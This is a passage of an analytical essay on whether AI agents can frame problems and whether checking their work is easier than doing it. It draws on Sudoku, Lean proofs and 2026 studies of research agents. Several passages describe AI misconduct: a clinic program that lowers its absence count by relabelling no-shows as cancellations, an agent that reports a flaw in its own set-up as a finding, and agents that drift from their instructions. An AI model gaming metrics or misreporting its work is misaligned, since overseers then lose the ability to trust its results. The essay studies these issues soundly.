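There is some reason to expect AI to take over framing, because agents already make many smaller framing decisions during long tasks, and those that pass work to other agents have to write briefs for them.

But the smaller decisions come with feedback that the largest one lacks. If the clinic's agent chooses a bad definition of "late", it may notice that the results don't fit the manager's request. If the request itself is the mistake, the agent has nothing to check it against unless it asks her or learns more about the clinic. Practice on the smaller decisions may therefore prepare an agent less well for the largest one.

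METR's tests suggest that models can be good at solving hard tasks but poor at framing and verification. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, though, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations to include more tasks requiring judgement. In one, which was mostly a test of framing, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, which tested verification, models scored philosophical arguments without an answer key and did worse than people.

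Other results support the view that AI will learn to frame problems. In one AI safety project, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and agents designed all the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found in *TasteVal* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

Anthropic also tested judgement using 129 moments from records of its researchers' work, each chosen because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

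Anthropic had picked moments when people did badly, so it also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong. The models won only about 20 percent of those. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, and a fraction $q$ of all moments resemble the first set, its overall success rate is $0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$. This reaches one half, where Mythos Preview would match the researchers, only when $q$ is about 0.68. That would mean the researchers did badly about two-thirds of the time, which seems unlikely. The increase from 51 to 64 percent is still a sign that this kind of judgement is improving, although one model's verdict on another isn't the strongest evidence.

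### Shorter briefs

People who expect AI to take over both parts also argue that even if models don't write the briefs, each generation needs shorter ones, which leaves people less framing to do. Anthropic describes an engineer who gave Claude some text and access to the computers when tens of thousands of jobs were crashing. In about two hours, Claude found the single setting responsible and confirmed a fix. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate without corrections rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, though the judge was again a Claude model.

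In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his students had produced the plan. But he stopped before testing whether the business worked, and the model's estimate of its chance of success was only 20 to 40 percent.

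A short brief can understate how much framing a person does if many corrections follow it. When Mollick asked for a fun website based on W. H. Auden's demanding literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions, but either way he did some of the framing through his corrections.

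The length of briefs in everyday use won't settle the question either, because people give better models bigger jobs. Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical Claude Code task rose by about 25 percent in the seven months to April 2026. So briefs might stay the same length even if a given task needed less explanation. Usage records would help more if companies sorted them by the kind of decision. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* suggests categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". If the second category grew while people made fewer corrections, that would be evidence that they were handing over some of the framing.

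To test whether AI is taking over both framing and verification, researchers could give successive generations of models the same tasks, with versions of each brief ranging from a page to a sentence. They would count all the time people spent writing the brief, answering questions and making corrections until the client accepted the work. If it is, the total should fall with each generation.

The test would also need clients who want different things. Suppose ten clinics send the same one-sentence request, but nine worry about idle doctors and one worries about diabetic patients who skip their check-ups. An agent that always builds the program for idle doctors would satisfy 90 percent of its clients without finding out what any of them wanted. An agent that could take over the framing would also satisfy the tenth clinic, by asking a question or looking at its records.

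## The case that checking is easier than doing

Even if an agent worked out what the tenth clinic wanted, the clinic would still have to check whether the program did it. Some people expect this check to be easy, even if framing stays hard, because recognising a good result usually takes less work than producing one. This difference in effort is the checking asymmetry. If it holds for most work, one person can supervise far more than she could do herself.

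### A Sudoku grid and P versus NP

The intuition comes partly from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs. Suppose a Sudoku puzzle gives 30 of its 81 digits and leaves 51 cells blank. Checking a finished grid means confirming that it keeps the given digits and that no row, column or box repeats a digit. There are 27 such groups of nine cells, so the checker reads 243 digits. Someone who tried every way of filling the blanks could face

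$$9^{51} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{48}$$

grids. Good methods rule out most of these early, and a computer solves a newspaper puzzle almost instantly, but the gap returns as puzzles get bigger. On a grid with $N$ rows, checking takes about $3N^2$ readings. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such grid in time that grows only as a fixed power of $N$.

That belief follows from a conjecture called P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence, such as a filled grid, that an algorithm can check in time bounded the same way. If the conjecture is right, some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Factoring seems to be another example. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that recovering two 1,000-digit primes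 from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second.

We can learn much less about ordinary work from the conjecture. NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture can't show that most problems are like that. Unlike the clinic, Sudoku also has a complete written rule for what counts as a solution.

Even with a complete rule, some claims are harder to check than others. One wrongly cancelled appointment is enough to prove that the clinic's program makes mistakes, but proving that it never will takes more than any single case. The manager can quickly confirm that a timetable respects every doctor's hours, but to confirm that it is the best one, she would have to rule out all the others.

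Checking can even be harder than doing. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty disappears if the person who made the number also supplies the primes. A client can likewise refuse work that arrives without evidence. For example, the clinic could require the agent to record a reason for every change to a patient's status, which would make the relabelled absences much easier to find.

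### Evaluation and generation

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made a well-known version of the argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do much of the research on making AI safe while people evaluated the results. This saves effort only if evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he argued is true in a wide range of fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would do better.

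Leike also estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. He noted that separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time even if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees can also miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that the paper is right.

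He listed exceptions himself. Without laboratory equipment, shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, and the market is often full of poor products. Flaws that someone has hidden on purpose may be much harder to find than honest mistakes. And if a reviewer is afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw hidden in it.

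The clinic's manager is sometimes like the smartphone shopper. She can see in a minute that a reminder scolds patients, though she couldn't have written the program that sends it. With the relabelled absences, she is more like the person buying supplements, since the monthly report looks good whether or not more patients are coming. The decisive check is still quick, but she has to think of comparing arrivals before and after, which would show 85 a day in both cases.

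In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that a bug is much easier to confirm once somebody has pointed to it. This helps with reported bugs, but confirming them doesn't show that there are no others.

### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei, another AI researcher, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts. A quick and accurate verifier allows more attempts and gives each one a clearer score. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

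Wei names five properties that make a task suitable. One of his examples is a geometry problem of the kind that Google's AlphaEvolve solves by generating many candidates and keeping the best. The task is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a fixed size. The clinic's program does much worse on the same five properties:

| Property | Packing hexagons | The clinic's program |
|---|---|---|
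| People agree on what a good solution is | Smaller is better | Staff disagree about idle doctors and untreated patients |
| A check takes seconds | A computer tests whether the hexagons fit | Attendance takes months to measure |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | The clinic has one set of patients |
| The score tracks quality closely | The size is the goal | The count can fall while attendance stays the same |
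| The score can rank solutions | Yes, by size | Yes, by attendance |

Even an honest count of absences is noisy. If each of 100 patients a day independently has a 15 percent chance of staying away, the daily averages for two five-day weeks will typically differ by about 2.3 absences by chance. After a week, a program that cut absences from 15 to 13 a day would therefore be hard to tell from a useless one. For two three-month periods, the typical difference falls to about 0.65, and the improvement becomes fairly clear.

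As evidence for his law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much verifiability matters.

He also recognises tasks where the asymmetry is small or reversed. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

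People can make checking faster by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key or a set of software tests. Suppose the clinic spends six hours writing tests that cut each check from two hours to half an hour. After four versions of the program, the tests have saved as much time as they took to write. This helps only if passing the tests is good evidence that the work is acceptable, and often it isn't. Deciding what to test is also part of framing the problem, so the clinic has moved some of the effort from the end of the job to the beginning.

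Wei's law somewhat supports the idea that framing will stay hard to delegate for longer, because feedback on the choice of problem is slow and incomplete. But if AI takes over the most verifiable tasks first, as the law suggests, the work that people still need to check will be harder to check than average.

### Flaws the buyer doesn't know about

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks checking is not easy in general. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, a researcher who, on Wentworth's account, believes people can usually verify solutions without much trouble. Wentworth uses things in his house as examples, including his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't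 notice them when he bought the things because he didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

He expects the same when people delegate research to AI. Someone who doesn't understand the problem well enough to know what matters will accept work that is bad in ways she can't see.

In an example closer to the clinic, from the discussion below the essay, a client outsources part of an app and receives a large block of code. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that the code does what she wants and has no security holes. But stating what she wants precisely enough for the tools can take as much work as writing the code, and she may not know it that precisely.

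One reply in the same discussion is that the buyer only needs a refrigerator that is worth its price, not the best one. She can check that with a small part of the effort it would take to find every possible improvement. People who defer to specialists in this way get huge benefits, even though they can't check most of what they buy. Wentworth doesn't say how many household goods have serious hidden flaws, and finding out would mean researching a lot of them.

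Leike and Wentworth could both be right about the clinic. Checking the program takes two hours and writing it takes seven, so evaluation is easier than generation, as Leike would expect. But Wentworth would expect that someone could read reports for those two hours and still miss the relabelling. The important measure for delegation is how much checking it takes to catch the flaws that would change the decision to accept the program. An experienced receptionist might need only a few minutes, because she knows that "cancelled" is a suspicious status for someone who never called, but those minutes don't include the years it took her to learn that.

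### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics is the best case for cheap verification. In *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, gives the definition of a proof that he credits to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$. Each statement $A_i$ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones of the form

$$A_j \quad\text{and}\quad A_j \Rightarrow A_i$$

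A program can check a proof in a basic formal system one line at a time without understanding the argument. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has a richer set of rules but applies them just as mechanically.

Formal proofs also make checking easier than doing for problems where it otherwise wouldn't be. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that solving most open problems requires a proof of a general statement, rather than an object that a computer can test, like a filled Sudoku grid. A human expert would normally have to read the proof, but requiring it to be in Lean lets a computer check it instead.

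In 2026 AI proved major results that the proof checker Lean then confirmed. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a Millennium Prize Problem. Levent Alpöge also used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed.

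Problems whose solutions are easy to check can still be hard to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none.

Lean also leaves part of the verification to people. A mathematician puts a question into words, and someone translates it into a formal statement, defining any terms that Lean's library lacks. An AI system then supplies a proof, and Lean checks it against the formal statement. If one of the definitions is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the mathematician's question.

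Formal statements fairly often fail to match the intended ones. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Contributors have fixed 291 such mismatches. More than four-fifths were translation errors, where the original wording was accurate. In other cases, the original wording left something out or was itself mistaken.

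The wording of Erdős Problem 978, for example, left out some necessary conditions. The problem asks whether a polynomial $f$ of degree $k$ takes infinitely many values $f(n)$ that are "$(k-2)$-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power $k-2$ divides them. When people tried to formalise it, they found that one missing condition was that $k$ must be greater than 3. If $k = 3$, the question asks for infinitely many values that no prime divides at all. Only 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic polynomial takes those two values at most six times. A prover could therefore answer "no" in a few lines without addressing the problem Erdős cared about. Mathematicians reading the original would probably have skipped this trivial case automatically.

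A faithful formal translation of a problem can still miss the point. Vaught's conjecture states that no theory has a number of countable models strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis states that no size exists between those two, so the conjecture follows immediately from it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), another collection of open problems, rejected a formal version of the conjecture for this reason.

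To catch such mistakes, the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI provers on their statements. When they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find errors in the statements. More than a third of the collection consists of simple supporting results, many of which test whether the definitions behave as they should. Writing the statement before anyone has a proof to defend also helps. OpenAI used the collection's existing Navier–Stokes statement, with only minor technical changes, instead of writing its own.

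The remaining human check is usually much smaller than the one Lean has replaced. A reader has to understand a formal statement and its definitions, whereas the written Navier–Stokes proof runs to more than 90 pages. But the reader has to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition, so the check still requires an expert.

A paper's written argument can be wrong even when the Lean proof that comes with it is valid. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave a chatbot a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, which confirmed the theorem but hid the mistake in the original argument.

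Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work too. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives up to four orders higher, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs up to five. They don't claim that the paper's version is wrong, and the main theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma has to check it herself. Tian and Narayanan (2026) write in *From Formulation to Articulation* that the weakest indispensable link determines how far to trust a result.

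The same problem is worse in software because fewer requirements have an exact meaning. Niko Matsakis's *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026) gives the example of a warning that must appear "in a prominent fashion". No formula defines "prominent". The clinic could ask for a proof that its program never sends a message after eight in the evening, or that it never cancels an appointment without the patient's consent, but not for a proof that the reminders are polite.

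### Whether a correct proof is enough

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected on September 11, 2026, to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Terence Tao published on his blog, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

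They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem no longer means that anyone understands more. The clinic's count of missed appointments similarly lost its meaning once a program could lower it by relabelling patients.

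More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, declined to. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees with much of it but not with its ranking of goals. He writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others solve problems mainly in order to understand. He puts himself in the first group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

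Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees more strongly in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, so computer-verified proofs made by machines give them more to build on. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal but blames universities and journals, which rewarded output long before AI arrived. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will prove theorems well without learning to understand them.

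Once a theorem is stated correctly, the proof checker Lean does nearly all the verification for someone who only needs to know whether it is true. But someone who wants to understand why it is true still has most of the work to do after Lean accepts the proof. A better proof checker wouldn't settle whether verification is the easy part, because these two people want different things from mathematics.

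### What makes a check cheap

Checking is easy when the criterion is stable, feedback comes quickly and failures are visible. A Sudoku grid has all three properties, and a task that lacks even one can be hard to check. The bison diet has a fairly clear criterion, but the feedback takes years. Lean gives instant feedback on a formal statement with a missing condition, but only someone who reads the statement carefully will see the failure. The manager can judge a draft reminder in seconds, but her criterion isn't stable, because she is still working out what she wants as she reads.

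The clinic can give its program more of these properties. Before the work starts, the staff can agree to judge the program by the share of booked patients who attend. They can test its predictions on past records in minutes, although they must still wait to see whether the reminders change anyone's behaviour. They can also have the receptionist count arrivals separately, so that relabelling an absence no longer improves the score. These steps make verification easier, but someone has to devise them first, and that is mostly framing.

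## Whether AI can choose and frame research problems

The most direct tests of AI's ability to frame problems have used research tasks. Someone who wants to know why a language model misbehaves has to choose which explanations to pursue, which data would test them and how strong the evidence must be. Experts can judge those choices. Several studies in 2026 left some of these decisions to AI agents, and the studies' results seem to conflict. Agents failed badly at answering the questions behind two unpublished papers, but they beat experienced researchers at designing experiments and at finding ways to make models behave better.

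### Who formulates the problem

An AI agent can help shape a research problem without choosing it. Tian and Narayanan propose a scale for how much the AI contributes to choosing and framing the problem. At F-0, people give the system a target so specific that it only has to find a solution. At F-1, a person supplies a field, a broad aim or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem, conjecture or reformulation that changes the direction of the research. At F-2, the system has only broad guidance about the field. It identifies a question and explains why the question is new and important before anyone selects it for further work.

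At the clinic, an F-0 task would be to find out which of two reminder messages brings in more patients. If the manager instead asked how to reduce missed appointments, an agent would reach F-1 if it proposed studying how long patients had waited for their slots and that proposal changed the project's course. It would reach F-2 if she asked only for something worth studying in the clinic's records, and the agent proposed a question about diabetic check-ups with a good argument that nobody had answered it.

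Tian and Narayanan set a high bar for F-2. An agent doesn't reach it by rewording someone's problem, producing a close variant or adding a justification afterwards. They also want to know how the final question was chosen, because if an agent lists 50 questions and one is good, the researcher who picks that one has done much of the framing.

They draw on recent results in their own subject, information theory (the mathematics of communication and data compression). They conclude that AI is mainly changing how people find solutions, and that it remains unclear whether it will do much to formulate problems. This is better evidence of how people use AI than of what it can do, because a mathematician who gives a model a known conjecture doesn't find out whether the model could have proposed a better one.

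### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

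They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about models that predict from tables of data, and its goal was a detector that warns when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The clinic would want such a detector if its patients' habits changed after its program had learned to predict absences.

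The original authors wrote each question for the agent without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and aimed to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on AI models, credits for processors to run experiments, and web access. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the experiments. Eleven of the team's colleagues had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

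The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1, and both graders were confident in their verdicts. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Yet both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to those the graders had started with themselves, so the agents went wrong later.

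Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours examining the agents' logs, according to their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They describe five recurring failures.

One problem was the agents' poor judgement about what a publishable answer requires. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated artificially, then presented the disappointing results as findings.

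Another weakness was the agents' lack of creativity once a research design ran into trouble. In 15 rounds of review, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and claimed less, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment or approached the question differently. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded earlier ones.

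The agents also didn't backtrack far enough. They reran experiments and made small corrections, but neither abandoned the approach it had settled on and started again. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then never changed its approach again, although it had more than 100 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Tian and Narayanan might call this an F-1 contribution because it changed the direction of the research, but the agent did this by replacing the question with an easier one.

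The agents also managed time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. As the days went by, the agents stopped following their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

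Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It found a real dataset whose contents had changed over time, which was an improvement, but its paper had many of the same faults.

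Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed. Before the experiment, 12 colleagues gave a median estimate of 30 percent for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If they were right, and the two attempts were independent, both would still fail with probability

$$(1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$$

Even if an optimist were right, both papers would have been rejected about half the time. Neither came close to acceptance, but the logs are better evidence than the scores because they show the same mistakes in each run.

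There are other reasons for caution. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. The agents had to submit a paper rather than report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

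### Ordinary work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

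*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. In November, Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capability.

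A model that scores 65 percent may have done less than 65 percent of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Before the October test, Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

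Framing a problem can be hard to separate from checking the result. For example, while running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on how much text each model could generate too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

To see how much damage that can cause, suppose one model would answer 80 percent of the questions correctly but reasons at length, so the limit cuts off 22 percent of its answers at random. Its measured score drops to

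$$0.78 \times 0.80 \approx 0.62$$

A weaker model that answers 70 percent correctly, but briefly enough to avoid the limit, now appears better. The limit was a bad design choice, and designing an experiment is part of framing the problem. Anyone can make such mistakes in a pilot, which is meant to find them. It is more worrying that GPT-6 Astra then got many blank answers and did not treat its own set-up as a possible cause.

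Epoch's tests cover one organisation, which chose the tasks and wrote the standards. The models also had a single attempt and no help, whereas a new colleague can usually show someone a draft. But the tests are closer to real delegation than most benchmarks are, because the models had to work out much of what a good result would look like from background documents and examples.

### Where agents beat researchers

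The best results for AI come from the benchmark in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but their benchmark tests only the last two. It has eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model on or predicting which answers people will prefer. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The coding agent is the same in every run, so a model can't score well just by being good at programming.

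Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Every attempt, human or AI, could use one powerful processor for 40 hours and last no more than 120 hours overall. To compare a model with the baseline, they calculate

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

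where $s$ is the lower of the two final scores and $C(s)$ is the number of processor hours each side used to reach it. For the side with the lower score, they count all 40 hours. If an expert finishes with a score that the model had already reached after 20 hours, then $m = 40/20 = 2$, so the model made twice as good use of its experiments.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average $m$ of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because results often vary widely from task to task. The average is a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another gets $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5} \approx 1.4$. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

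This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress therefore consists of models reaching a given result sooner.

None of the results involved much invention. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the submissions that AI systems chose as final. It classified 72 percent as combining known methods and another 20 percent as only tuning a standard one. It found none with an important component missing from the existing literature, and the experts' submissions had none either. So the tasks seem to reward choosing and adapting ideas well, which is a large part of research but not what people usually mean by finding a new problem.

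Agents also did well in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The study builds on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

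For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared what it had learned with the others. The score came from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark $b$, it measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

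A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap, so $c_b = 0.5$. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. They succeeded with all ten behaviours, and the best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat it as a direct comparison.

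Chen and colleagues then gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 new runs, and compared these with 30 runs in which agents chose their own starting point. The two sets did about equally well. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods.

In those runs, the researchers' only extra contribution was a first method to try, which an agent had to test fairly but could then drop. In all 60 runs, people had already decided which behaviour was a problem, how to measure it and what a method was not allowed to do. The result suggests only that once people have framed a problem this completely, they add little by also suggesting where to start.

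### What people had decided in advance

It would be natural to explain the conflicting results by pointing to better models, but that doesn't work. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the rejected papers. It was also the model behind the agents that beat the safety researchers' ideas. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks it had an $m$ of 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78), which isn't clearly different from the best experts. The software around the model varied between studies, but the difference that stands out is how much people had settled before the agents began:

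| Test | What people supplied | What the agents had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unpublished papers | A question | Hypotheses, data, comparisons and when the evidence was sufficient | Experts rejected both |
| Work at Epoch | A task and a new employee's background information | How to do it and what a good result looked like | At best 65 percent of the standard in October, and no model met it in November |
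| Eight experiment-design tasks | A problem, data and a score | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | Up to 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency |
| Ten kinds of bad behaviour | Benchmarks and rules | How to train the model | Better than the best human idea in seven out of seven cases |

With a fixed score, an agent can tell whether its last attempt was an improvement, so it needs no special judgement to drop a bad idea. It can see how far it still has to go, which makes it harder to stop too early. The score also defines what counts as an answer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations had to work out for themselves.

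The agents were bad at this partly because they gave up on ideas after tests that were too small. The clinic could make the same mistake. Suppose a new reminder raises attendance from 85 to 90 percent. If the clinic sends it to 100 patients and compares them with 100 others, a standard statistical test will detect the improvement only about one time in five. With 700 patients in each group, it would do so about four times in five. If the small test shows no clear difference, the clinic may conclude that the reminder doesn't work. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and worked down, so a series of undersized tests left them with the least interesting one.

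Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of a fixed score directly. They made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model could not see its score or how the graders would calculate it. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the score. If Claude Opus 5.5 lost the same share as Opus 5.0, its advantage would shrink from 2.3 to about 1.1.

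In almost every messy run, the models still built their own tests of progress, which is a form of framing. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and its results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about what the graders would use. That seems more sensible, and is some evidence that models are getting better at deciding how to measure success when nobody tells them. But the tasks still had a definite measure of success, and their descriptions gave the models a fair chance of guessing it.

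In the study of bad behaviours, the agents succeeded partly because of how people had chosen the benchmarks. People picked several that measured the same behaviour in different ways, and inspected examples from each by hand. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to new tests.

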